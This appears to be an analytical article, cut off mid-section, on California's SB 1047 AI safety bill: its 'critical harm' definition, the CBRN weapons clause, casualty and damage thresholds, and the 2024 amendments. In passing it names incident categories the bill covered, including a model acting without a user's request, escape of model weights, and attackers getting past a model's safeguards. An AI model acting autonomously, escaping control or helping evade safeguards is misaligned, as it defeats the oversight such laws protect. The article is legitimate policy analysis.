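# Weapons of mass destruction in California's SB 1047: the "critical harm" definition and its 2024 amendments

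## The bill, its twelve versions and what depended on the definition

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence models. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The Legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have required companies that train such models to take precautions against catastrophes it called "critical harms". The first was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon that causes mass casualties. The others were cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, crimes by a model acting with little human oversight, and other harms of comparable severity.

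The weapons item had the same wording in September as in February, but the text around it changed. The Legislature printed the bill in twelve versions, and in several of them the drafters altered the words connecting a weapon to a model, the exceptions, or the neighbouring harms. Edits to the definition of critical harm also affected most of a developer's duties, because those duties referred to it. The developer had to test for critical harms, write a protocol against them and hold back a model that posed too great a risk of them.

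### Covered models and their derivatives

The bill imposed duties on developers of "covered models". The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined these as models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. In its June analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described the targets as "AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

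A model could also have been covered as a result of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on additional data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer. The state's Government Operations Agency was to reset both computing thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The dollar thresholds would have stayed in the statute, adjusted each year for inflation.

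Lighter changes produced a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer remained partly answerable. The term included a plain copy of a covered model, a copy combined with other software, and a copy altered by means other than fine-tuning, such as giving it access to tools. It also included a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but the final text oddly required this smaller fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million, a condition absent from the committee's June text. Read literally, a copy that someone fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither a covered model nor, on that ground, a derivative. The developer's tests still had to allow for "post-training modifications" of the model, which included fine-tuning at any cost, and this narrowed the gap.

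In February, when the bill was still titled the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), it had no dollar threshold and covered models of similar performance or general capability as well as those above the 10^26 figure. On 5 June Wiener deleted the performance test and added the $100 million floor. The California Legislature's 5 June text was also the first to distinguish derivative models from new ones, treating a model as new if its fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the original's training computation. Two weeks later the Assembly committee replaced that share with a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25.

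### The duties and the list of harms

Before training began, the developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, whose content depended on the list of critical harms. The protocol had to set out procedures that would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model, or a derivative, that poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It also had to identify a procedure to test for that risk. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, show the Attorney General the full version on request, and review the protocol each year.

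Before training, the developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and every copy and derivative under the developer's control. The requirement did not cover copies that outsiders had downloaded.

The next duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. It could not release the model or put it to such use if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative "will cause or materially enable" a critical harm. The wording in the committee's June text was "can cause or enable". Adding "materially" favours the developer,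 and so does replacing "can" with "will", since a model that can cause a critical harm will not necessarily do so.

The bill required a developer to report any "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to believe reasonably that one had occurred. Four kinds of event could qualify: a model acting other than at a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), a critical failure of controls, and unauthorised use to cause or materially enable a critical harm. An event counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, so a developer would arguably not have had to report the theft of a model that could not help anyone build a weapon or attack a power grid.

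The list of critical harms also affected parts of the bill beyond the developer's daily obligations. In the yearly statement of compliance, the developer had to assess the nature and magnitude of the critical harms that its model might cause. The agency had to set computing thresholds that covered models posing a significant risk of such harms. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which had to approve the agency's regulations, was to include one expert in CBRN weapons.

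The bill protected employees who told the authorities that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small to be a covered model. This does not quite fit the final definition of critical harm, which covers only harms that a covered model or its derivative causes or materially enables. On a strict reading, a smaller model could never pose such a risk. A court would probably have read the clause broadly, since its purpose was clear.

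Some provisions did not depend on the list of critical harms. In the final text, developers had to be able to shut down every covered model, whatever its capabilities. Operators of large computing clusters had to check the identity and intentions of customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. The Attorney General could seek civil penalties from developers for violations that caused death, bodily harm, damage to property or theft, or that amounted to an imminent threat to public safety. The penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one.

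Until June, the list of harms helped determine which covered models were subject to the bill's duties, so even the shutdown duty depended on it. The list was part of the definition of "hazardous capability", which meant a covered model's capability to be used to enable one of the harms, and "critical harm" was defined only by cross-reference to the list. A developer who could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability, or came close to one, could make a "positive safety determination" and avoid the protocol, the shutdown requirement and most of the other duties. Wiener renamed this a "limited duty exemption" in the 16 April text and made the assessment optional. The Assembly committee abolished the exemption in June. After that, every covered model was subject to the duties, and the definition determined what they required.

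Under the final text, harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere is not a critical harm. If a model can recite a laboratory step that any university textbook contains, the developer therefore need not test for that output or build safeguards against it, and the output cannot block the model's release. Removing this exception would have changed several obligations without any edit to the sections that impose them.

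### How the text changed

A California bill can change at several points. Its author can rewrite it between hearings, which the record shows as "author's amendments". A committee can approve it on condition that the text changes ("do pass as amended"), and the full chamber can amend it on the floor. If the second chamber passes a changed version, the first must vote to accept the changes. Staff then prepare the enrolled bill, the final copy that goes to the Governor. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists the twelve versions of SB 1047, and FastDemocracy's action log shows the stage that produced each one.

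| Version (2024) | Stage that produced it | Change to the definition of the harms |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduction by Wiener | Starting text, inside "hazardous capability" |
| 20 March | Author's amendments, before Senate Judiciary | None |
| 8 April | Senate Judiciary Committee, vote of 2 April | None |
| 16 April | Author's amendments, before Senate Governmental Organization | None |
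| 30 April | Author's amendments, before Senate Appropriations | None to the three specific harms |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | None to the three specific harms |
| 5 June | Author's amendments, before Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection | Yes: opening words and the item on crimes by a model |
| 20 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, vote of 18 June | Yes: "critical harm" gets its own definition, and mass casualties join two more items |
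| 3 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee, vote of 2 July | Official digest keeps "cause or enable" |
| 19 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee, vote of 15 August | Yes, here or on 22 August: "materially enable" |
| 22 August | Assembly floor | Final wording in place |
| 3 September | Enrolment | None |

The California Legislature marks deletions and additions in each amended print, so each print also shows the previous version's wording. The 8 April text matches February's list of harms and has no marks there, so the March wording was the same. The 5 June print shows that the weapons, cyberattack and crime items in the 16 May text, before Wiener's edits, were still those of February. The catch-all item covered "other threats" in April and "other grave threats" on 5 June, and "grave" could have entered in any of the three prints from 30 April on. The official digests help with the July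 and August versions. The digest of the 3 July text, which Plural reproduces, has "cause or enable a critical harm", and the enrolled digest has "cause or materially enable".

The formal stage at which a bill is amended does not always show who proposed the change. The log ties the 19 August version to a vote of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, but according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Wiener drew up the amendments himself after conversations with industry, academics and the open-source community. The privacy committee did propose the June changes itself, and its analysis records Wiener's commitment to keep working with it on terminology, enforcement and whistleblower protection.

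### Supporters, opponents and votes

In the California legislature, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside organisation that backs it, not the legislator who writes it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI. The committee's analysis lists the main opponents as the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, all business or technology trade associations.

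Meta, which publishes its Llama models for others to download and build on, also objected. Its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the editorial board of the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the company shared Wiener's goals but feared the bill's effect on innovation, particularly on open source. Another Meta executive, Rob Sherman, went further in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, writing that the bill would make the AI ecosystem "less safe" and would "rely on standards that do not exist". The open-source concern has a clear basis in the bill's text, because a developer's safeguards also had to address critical harms from derivatives, and a company that has published its weights has little control over what others make from them.

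The privacy committee called the requirements "not onerous". It pointed to the $100 million floor and to the shutdown rule, which applied only to models the developer controlled. It also said the risk assessments largely matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. That last argument depends on those claims being true, and the committee's own analysis opens with a letter from current and former AI company employees who doubted that the companies would police themselves.

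The bill met almost no opposition in the Senate. Three committees passed it without a vote against, and the full Senate approved it 32 to 1 on 21 May, with seven senators not voting, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. Opposition grew in the Assembly, where the committee votes went from 8–0 in June to 9–1 in July and 11–3 in August. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August. Some accounts give 48 to 15, but the Legislature's action log lists 16 noes, and 15 is the number of members who did not vote.

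The bill then had to return to the Senate for a confirmation vote, as Ghaffary (2024) reported that day in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*. On 29 August the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 30 to 9, with eight more votes against than in May, and the bill went to the Governor on 9 September.

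## The weapons clause word by word

The first harm in the California Legislature's February text was the "creation or use" of a weapon of one of four kinds (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) "in a manner that results in mass casualties". The enrolled bill, which reached the Governor in September, kept the same wording and punctuation. It only moved the clause from section 22602(n)(1)(A), in the definition of "hazardous capability", to section 22602(g)(1)(A), in the definition of "critical harm".

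The California Legislature's 16 April print, which marks Wiener's edits, shows no changes to the weapons clause. Elsewhere in the bill, he renamed the positive safety determination and shortened the list of outside guidance that a developer had to follow.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for the hearing of 2 April, records only one request to change the clause. It came from a supporter of the bill, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The institute pointed out that property damage counted for cyberattacks and for crimes by a model but not for weapons. It recommended adding property damage to the weapons item, but the drafters never did so.

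Wiener's heavy amendments in August cut back other parts of the bill, but any attack that met the weapons clause in February would still have met it in September. The wording around the clause did change, and that wording determines whether a model's part in an attack is enough to meet the definition of critical harm.

### "Creation or use"

"Creation" and "use" can apply to different people. If a chemist makes a nerve agent and sells it to someone who releases it in a station, the chemist has created a weapon and the buyer has used it. A model that gave either of them enough help would be involved in a critical harm if the release caused mass casualties.

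The clause does not mention acquiring a weapon. If a group used a model to plan the theft of an existing warhead, it would not have created a weapon, so the clause would apply only when the group used the warhead. The developer could then argue that its model had enabled the theft and not the use. A court might well have rejected that argument, since the group could not have used the warhead without stealing it, but the text leaves room for it. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, replaced "use" with "release". Its list of dangers includes expert-level help in the "creation or release" of such a weapon, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

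SB 1047's weapons clause also sets no conditions on who the attacker is, the motive, or where the attack happens. The item on crimes by a model applies only to conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. The weapons item has no such condition, so it would cover a government's use of a chemical weapon in a war as well as a terrorist's. The victims do not have to be in California either. The cyberattack item has a connection to the state because the bill defines "critical infrastructure" by the effect its loss would have there, but the weapons clause would cover an attack with a biological weapon on another continent.

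### What counts as a weapon

The bill defines "person", "fine-tuning" and "model weight", but not "weapon" or any of the four kinds. In ordinary usage, a chemical weapon poisons people, and a biological weapon infects them or exposes them to a toxin. A nuclear weapon gets its explosive force from splitting or fusing atoms. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The usual example is the "dirty bomb", which scatters the material with conventional explosives.

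The four adjectives narrow the clause considerably. If a model helped someone design a conventional bomb that killed a thousand people, the weapons clause would not apply. The harm would have to qualify under another item, most likely the catch-all for grave harms of comparable severity.

California's Penal Code already had a much fuller definition of "weapon of mass destruction" for the purposes of its own article, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces. It names individual chemical agents, including sarin, VX, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide. It covers improvised nuclear devices and devices that spread radioactive material, including containers that release it without an explosion. It also covers an aircraft, vessel or vehicle used as a destructive weapon, which the four adjectives in SB 1047 would exclude.

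That definition would not have governed SB 1047, because it applies only to its own article and the bill did not refer to it. The bill's item on crimes by a model mentions the Penal Code, so the drafters knew how to make such a reference. Without a reference to the definition, a court would probably have started from the ordinary meaning of "weapon" and might also have consulted the Penal Code.

The weapons clause would have needed clarification most for biology, where the same organism can be a research sample or a weapon. The Penal Code addresses this with the concept of "weaponization", the deliberate processing, preparation, packaging or synthesis of a substance for use as a weapon. It also exempts the lawful use of chemicals in industry and agriculture, and scientific research by institutions that have registered where the law requires it. SB 1047 had neither the concept nor the exemptions.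 If a dangerous virus accidentally escaped from a laboratory studying it for a vaccine, the better reading is that nobody had created or used a weapon. The bill's catch-all might still have applied, depending on the size of the outbreak and a model's role in it.

### A result and not an attempt

The phrase "in a manner that results in mass casualties" might qualify only "use", in which case creating a weapon would be a critical harm even if nobody ever used it. Or it might qualify both "creation" and "use", so that neither counts unless it results in mass casualties. The bill also left open how many casualties count as "mass".

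The second reading is much stronger. "Creation" and "use" share the object "weapon", and the qualifying phrase follows that object, so it naturally applies to both. The definition is also a list of harms, and a weapon that has been created but not used has not yet harmed anyone. People who worked with the bill read it this way too. In the letter that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, the Future of Life Institute wrote that "CBRN risk only qualifies if it results in mass casualties". The committee itself told senators that the definition required a substantial level of "potential carnage". In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described the ban on releasing a model as one for extreme cases, involving "unreasonable risks of mass casualties or massive economic damages".

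The word "creation" still matters, even though people usually die when someone uses a weapon rather than when someone builds it. A group growing a pathogen for an attack might let it escape before the attack, and the resulting epidemic would come from the weapon's creation rather than its use. The word also helps connect a model to an attack when the model helped build the weapon and someone else used it months later.

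### The finding on weapons of mass destruction

The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" comes from a different part of the bill, Section 2, which contains the Legislature's findings, its stated reasons for acting. There the Legislature warns that AI could help people to create weapons of mass destruction and could assist the "proliferation" of such weapons. After the words "such as", it names biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and it adds weapons with "cyber-offensive capabilities". The finding does not mention radiological weapons. Its wording is the same in the February, April and enrolled texts, so it was never changed to match the weapons clause.

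The mismatch would have had little legal effect. Findings can help a court interpret a statute, but they impose no duties, and the words "such as" make the three kinds examples. The operative clause names radiological weapons, and so does the provision that reserved a seat on the Board of Frontier Models for a CBRN expert. Senator Scott Wiener's descriptions were just as loose. In March he told Politico that "weapons of mass destruction" were among the risks to get ahead of, and when the Assembly passed the bill, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from his office, again mentioned only chemical, nuclear and biological weapons.

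The finding treats "proliferation" as a threat in its own right, but the clause does not. Proliferation is the spread of weapons to people or states that did not have them, and it can happen without anyone being hurt. Under the clause, a model that helped ten groups obtain weapons would not have contributed to a critical harm until one of the weapons caused mass casualties, even though the risk would have been clear much earlier.

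### Where the wording came from

Senator Scott Wiener was worried about weapons before he introduced SB 1047. In September 2023 he published SB 294, an "intent bill", which legislators put into print to attract comments before they write the full text. His office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* warned that future language models "could lower the barriers to causing large-scale societal harm", and gave the misuse of biology and chemical weapons as examples. It did not mention nuclear or radiological weapons.

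SB 294 was an outline. The law firm Akin noted in *California Senate Bill 294* that the bill did not define the "frontier" models it was about. The bill never advanced, according to a later update to BABL AI's *California Bill Calls for AI Regulation and Proposed Research Cloud* (2023). But several of its ideas returned in SB 1047, including safety testing, identity checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing, and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Wiener had said that he would refine the framework over the autumn and bring a fully developed policy to the Legislature in January, so at least the general scheme of SB 1047 clearly came from SB 294.

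About six weeks after SB 294, on 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" is the closest forerunner of the clause. It covered broadly capable models that perform, or that someone could easily modify to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons, one that enables powerful cyberattacks, and one that evades human control.

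SB 1047 lists the four kinds of weapon in the same sequence as the executive order. Its three specific harms also follow the executive order's sequence of weapons, cyberattacks and models acting without human control. The two texts treat safeguards similarly. A model could meet the federal definition even if its developer had added protections against misuse, and under SB 1047's February text a model could count as having a hazardous capability even if the capability appeared only after outside experts had modified it.

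| Text | Acts | Weapons | Does it require casualties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release on SB 294, September 2023 | Misuse | Biology, chemical weapons and "other dangerous technologies" | No |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Design, synthesis, acquisition, use | All four kinds | No |
| SB 1047, finding | Creation, proliferation | Biological, chemical and nuclear, as examples | No |
| SB 1047, weapons clause | Creation, use | All four kinds | Yes, mass casualties |

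These similarities make borrowing plausible but do not prove it. "Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" is a stock phrase in defence and emergency planning, and two drafters could easily have used it independently. The California Senate Judiciary Committee connected the bill to the order on other points. It said the threshold of 10^26 operations was the same in both, and it called the bill's safety duties "generally aligned" with the order's focus. According to Wikipedia's article on the bill, Wiener said that the bill drew heavily on the order, but that claim concerns the bill as a whole. Neither source traces the weapons wording to the order.

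The mass-casualty requirement did not come from the federal definition, which has nothing like it. The difference suits the purposes of the two texts. The order's definition was used to identify models the government wanted information about, and a lowered barrier to weapons is enough for that. SB 1047 could keep a model off the market, but only to prevent disasters.

President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This would not have affected the weapons clause if SB 1047 had become law, because the clause's meaning did not depend on the order.

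### Cases in which nobody has died

The clause could help prevent mass casualties, even though its definition required them, because the duties in the final text, such as the ban on releasing a dangerous model, depended on the risk of a critical harm and not on its occurrence. The February text also applied before any harm occurred because it relied on a model's capabilities, and a model can be able to help with a weapon long before anyone asks it to. Unlike the final bill, the February text also barred a developer without a positive safety determination from beginning training while there was an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, might use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.

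Before a model is released, applying the word "results" requires a forecast. If experts testing the model find that it can guide a beginner through a difficult step in growing a pathogen, no weapon exists yet, so the developer has to estimate how likely somebody is to get from that step to a working weapon and then to mass casualties. If the help could lead at worst to a poisoning with two or three victims, the weapons clause would give the developer no reason to hold the model back.

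Suppose the police seize a nerve agent before anyone can use it, and its makers had relied on a model to produce it. On the better reading of the clause, no critical harm has occurred because nobody has been hurt, but the developer would still have had obligations. If the makers had got past the model's safeguards, that could be a critical failure of controls, which the developer would have had to report as a safety incident if it raised the risk of a critical harm. Unauthorised use "to cause or materially enable critical harm" is another kind of incident, but it fits less well because the harm never came about. The seizure would also have been strong evidence at the developer's next yearly review.

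It is harder to say whether a toxic industrial chemical counts as a chemical weapon. If attackers opened the valves of a chlorine tank at a water treatment plant and the gas killed hundreds of people in the town beside it, a developer could argue that the chlorine was not a chemical weapon because nobody made it as one. For its own offences, however, the Penal Code treats the deliberate release of a dangerous industrial chemical as use of a weapon of mass destruction if the person intends harm and puts people at risk. A California court would probably have read SB 1047 the same way, given the bill's purpose. If not, the catch-all could still have covered the attack, and so could the cyberattack item if the attackers had opened the valves by hacking the plant's controls.

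The bill's clause also required much more than the Penal Code does. If the town had evacuated in time, the attackers would still have committed the Penal Code's version of the act, because putting people at risk is enough, but there would have been no critical harm under SB 1047.

A hoax, such as an envelope of flour sent with a threatening letter, might cause a panic, and people might even die in the crush, but nobody would have created or used any of the four kinds of weapon. If a model wrote the letter, its developer would learn almost nothing from that about the risk of a real attack.

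A real device that fails is different, and its significance depends on why it failed. If the model's instructions were wrong, the failure is some evidence that the model is less dangerous than it seemed. But if the instructions were sound and the device failed because of a flat battery, the model has brought someone close to a mass killing, and its developer could hardly call the risk reasonable without changing something. Neither failure is a critical harm under the clause, but the two would have counted differently under the developer's duty to assess risk.

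A device that partly works and kills three people would probably also fall outside the clause, since three deaths are unlikely to be mass casualties. The Attorney General could still have sought a penalty if the deaths resulted from a breach of duty, such as releasing the model despite an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer's duties were based on the risk of mass casualties, but a much smaller harm was enough for a penalty if the developer breached them.

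## Mass casualties, the $500 million figure and the harms listed beside weapons

The weapons clause counted only casualties, but the next two items on the list, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes by a model, at first counted only money. The California Legislature's February text required at least $500 million of damage for each, however many people died. If hackers used a model to wreck a power station, the attack was a listed harm if it did $600 million of damage, even if nobody was hurt. If they shut down hospital equipment, killing 300 patients and doing $50 million of damage, only the catch-all could have covered it.

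The weapons clause had the opposite gap, since it would not have covered a dirty bomb that closed a port for years but hurt nobody, however much the clean-up cost.

In June the Assembly's privacy committee extended the cyberattack and crime items to cover mass casualties. The marked-up bill in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) adds "mass casualties or" before the dollar figure in both items. From 20 June, enough casualties would satisfy any of the three specific items, but cost alone would satisfy only those two.

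The committee explained its main amendments one by one but gave no reason for this one. It did say that it had updated language throughout the bill to clarify its scope. One of its examples suggests a motive. The committee criticised the causal test, a different part of the definition, because under it the bill might not cover a robot that goes on a stabbing spree. But a stabbing spree causes little financial damage, so the robot could not have met the old item on crimes by a model even with a better causal test. Adding casualties solved that problem, though the committee did not make the connection.

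There is a reasonable case for the reverse change, the property-damage measure for weapons that the Future of Life Institute had requested, since contamination can empty a district without killing anyone. But the cleanup cost after a radiological or biological attack depends heavily on how clean the authorities require buildings to be, so a developer would have had to forecast public policy as well as the attack. The drafters did not explain why they left the measure out.

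### How many casualties are "mass"

No version of the bill defined "casualties" or specified how many counted as "mass casualties". In military and emergency use, casualties include the injured as well as the dead. The bill's wording supports that reading. In the California Legislature's enrolled text, the item on crimes by a model lists "death" and "great bodily injury" separately, so the drafters wrote "death" when they meant only deaths. The bill doesn't specify how badly hurt a person must be to count.

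Emergency planners call an event a mass-casualty incident when it produces more patients than local services can handle. The threshold therefore varies by place, and a bus crash can qualify in a rural county. That meaning fits the bill poorly, because the bill would then list harms as small as a bus crash alongside $500 million of damage.

An opponent could fairly object that the bill required a developer to judge the risk of an event without specifying how large the event had to be. Two companies with identical test results might reach opposite conclusions because one set the threshold at ten deaths and the other at a thousand. "Mass casualties" is a fair example of the missing standards that Rob Sherman of Meta complained about. The California Chamber of Commerce also complained about unclear drafting, but the passages the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection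 quoted are about the shutdown rule and the exemption from the bill's duties.

One reply is that the harms listed beside "mass casualties" indicate its scale. From June the bill treated mass casualties and $500 million of damage as alternatives, which suggests that the drafters thought them roughly equal in severity. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it weighs the cost of a safety rule. At that rate, $500 million corresponds to just under 40 deaths. The bill contained no such conversion and a court could have ignored it, but it suggests a threshold of dozens of victims rather than three or thousands. The 2025 law set a similar threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*.

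A better reply is that a number would have added little precision to a forecast. Suppose tests show that a model can help a beginner make a nerve agent. The developer would learn something about how much easier an attack has become, but the death toll would depend on the crowd, the ventilation and luck. No developer could say in advance whether an attack would kill 40 people or 60. A fixed number would also have let a developer argue that the most likely attack would fall just short of it.

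That reply works less well for smaller numbers of casualties. If a model's help could lead only to small poisonings of perhaps five to twenty people, the developer's duties under the weapons clause depend entirely on where the line for mass casualties falls. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an undated guide that defends the bill, describes "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" as extremely common legal standards. They are, but they govern how careful a developer must be and don't settle how large the harm must be.

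The state agency in charge of the computing thresholds could not have settled the number of casualties either. According to the summary, it was to issue binding rules on those thresholds and on audits, but its safety guidance for developers was voluntary. It could have suggested a number, but a court would have had to choose one.

### What counts towards $500 million

The $500 million figure is less exact than it looks beside "mass casualties", because the bill did not define "damage". The cost of repairing a sabotaged power station obviously counts. Lost business, ransom payments and emergency response costs are less certain to count. In the enrolled bill, the item on crimes by a model includes crimes that result in "property loss", which makes little sense unless stolen money can count as damage. A court would therefore probably have read "damage" to cover at least some financial losses,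 and it would be hard to read the same word more narrowly in the cyberattack item.

Whether damage reaches $500 million also depends on which losses can be added together. For cyberattacks, the February text counted damage from a single incident or several related ones, and the final text's phrase "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" has much the same effect. The item on crimes by a model never had such a rule. If copies of one model stole $1,000 from each of 500,000 people, the losses would total exactly $500 million. The natural reading is that the thefts count together, because the item measures the damage resulting from the model's conduct.

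The figure stayed at $500 million throughout 2024, but the drafters added a yearly adjustment for inflation. The adjustment appears in the 5 June text but not in the February or 16 April texts, so they added it in the version of 30 April, 16 May or 5 June. The 5 June version is the most likely, because Wiener added an almost identical adjustment that day to the new $100 million floor for covered models.

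From 1 January 2026, the dollar amounts in the definition would have been adjusted each year in line with the California Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers, rounded to the nearest $100. With inflation at 3 percent a year, ten adjustments would have raised the $500 million threshold to about $672 million. Without them, inflation would have reduced the threshold's real value to about $372 million in original dollars over the same period, and the bill would gradually have covered smaller disasters.

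The adjustment did not apply to the weapons clause, which has no dollar amount. The catch-all has no figure either, but it requires harm of comparable severity to the other items, so its standard for purely financial harm would presumably have risen with theirs.

### How the neighbouring items changed

The drafters rewrote the items beside weapons several times, and not always in the same direction.

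| Item | February | 5 June | 20 June | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | $500 million of damage, from one incident or several related ones | Unchanged | Mass casualties or $500 million | Same measures, but only where a model is "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" the attack |
| Crimes by a model | $500 million of damage; the model acts "autonomously" and a human doing the same would violate the Penal Code | Adds "the necessary mental state", and requires bodily harm, theft or harm to property | Mass casualties or $500 million; a serious or violent felony | Same measures; limited human oversight; death, great bodily injury, property damage or loss; a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or soliciting or aiding one |
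| Catch-all | "Other threats" of comparable severity | "Other grave threats" (perhaps from 30 April or 16 May) | "Other grave harms" | Unchanged |

#### Cyberattacks and "precise instructions"

The June text covered cyberattacks in general, provided that a model caused or enabled the harm. Under the enrolled bill, the model must carry out the attack or give precise instructions for it. FastDemocracy's log lists three amendments that could have added this limit, dated 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. August is more likely, because the section-by-section summary that includes the limit also describes other features of the August bill, such as the $10 million minimum cost for fine-tuning.

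The summary mentions only a model that gives precise instructions, not one that conducts an attack itself. The bill may have left out this more alarming case too, in which case the words "conducting, or" fixed the mistake, or the summary may have shortened the item. The summary is a poor guide to exact wording, because it also omits "mass casualties" from both the cyberattack and crime items, although the June committee had added it.

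There is no clear record of who asked for the limit. The Chamber of Commerce had argued that liability should rest with the user who intended harm, because a developer could not foresee every possible misuse. The limit is partly in line with that position, since a model that merely helps a hacker write better code would no longer count. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also proposed changes in a letter of 23 July to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee. The timing means the letter could have prompted the limit, but the proposal reported by the Los Angeles Times was to hold companies responsible for catastrophes that had happened instead of enforcing rules beforehand, which has no obvious connection with precise instructions.

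The drafters never applied the requirement of precise instructions to weapons. Suppose a model tells a hacker, in general terms, which kind of industrial equipment tends to be badly protected, and the hint leads to a successful attack on a water system. The cyberattack item does not apply, because the model gave no precise instructions. If a model tells a group, equally generally, why its attempts to produce a pathogen keep failing, and the group goes on to kill hundreds of people with it, the weapons clause can apply, provided that the model's help was important enough to have "materially enabled" the attack.

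The bill may treat cyberattacks and weapons differently because programmers constantly use AI models for security work, and the same knowledge serves attackers and defenders. A broad cyberattack item might have made ordinary coding help a legal risk. This argument is weaker than it looks, because much of biology is also useful to both sides. A better justification is that vague advice can greatly help someone stuck on a laboratory problem, who often lacks practical skill rather than a recipe.

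#### Crimes by a model

The February item covered conduct that would violate the Penal Code "if undertaken by a human", but it did not specify the human's mental state. This was a flaw because most crimes require a mental state such as intent, and the same act can be murder or a blameless accident depending on what the person was thinking.

Wiener's 5 June edits supplied "the necessary mental state", which solved one problem but created another. A software error in a model driving a fleet of lorries could cause a fatal pile-up, and a human who caused the same pile-up deliberately would be a murderer. Read literally, the new wording therefore treated nearly every deadly accident as a crime, though the item still required $500 million of damage.

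The privacy committee kept this approach but limited the item to a "serious or violent felony". California law lists serious and violent felonies, and the lists are used mainly in sentencing repeat offenders. They include murder, arson and robbery but generally not theft or fraud without force. A model that stole $500 million from bank accounts without force would have met the item on 5 June but probably not on 20 June. The committee did not explain the choice. Excluding such a theft seems odd for an item with a financial threshold, and it may not have been intentional.

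The enrolled bill covered such thefts again. It includes any Penal Code crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, which excludes offences that require no fault. It also dropped the instruction to imagine a human with the required mental state. It is unclear whether something about the model's behaviour would then have had to resemble intent or recklessness, and a court would have had little guidance.

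The drafters also replaced "autonomously" with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The new phrase is probably broader, since a model can work with limited supervision and still be following someone's orders. It is also badly placed, because the enrolled text applies it to the "conduct" when the drafters must have meant the model. These changes were in place by 22 August. As with the cyberattack limit, the available explanations for the August amendments are general. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that they were meant to address stakeholders' concerns while keeping AI safe.

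#### The catch-all

In the last item, adding "grave" changes little, because the harm already had to be comparable to the others. Replacing "threats" with "harms" in June matters slightly more. A court might have held that a stockpile of nerve agent was a severe enough threat to public safety even though no one had yet suffered from it, but it would be much harder to call the stockpile a harm. The committee gave no specific reason for this edit, but it fits its decision to rebuild the definition around harms instead of capabilities.

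The catch-all is hard to apply when a specific item almost covers an event. If a model's imprecise hints lead to a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage, the harm is comparable in severity to the listed ones. But a developer would argue that the drafters deliberately limited cyberattacks to precise instructions, and that the catch-all should not undo that limit. The developer could make the same argument about weapons attacks that cause few casualties.

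### The Tokyo sarin attack and the anthrax letters

Two attacks that predate large AI models help to test the threshold. Suppose that in both cases a covered model had materially enabled the attackers and none of the bill's exceptions applied.

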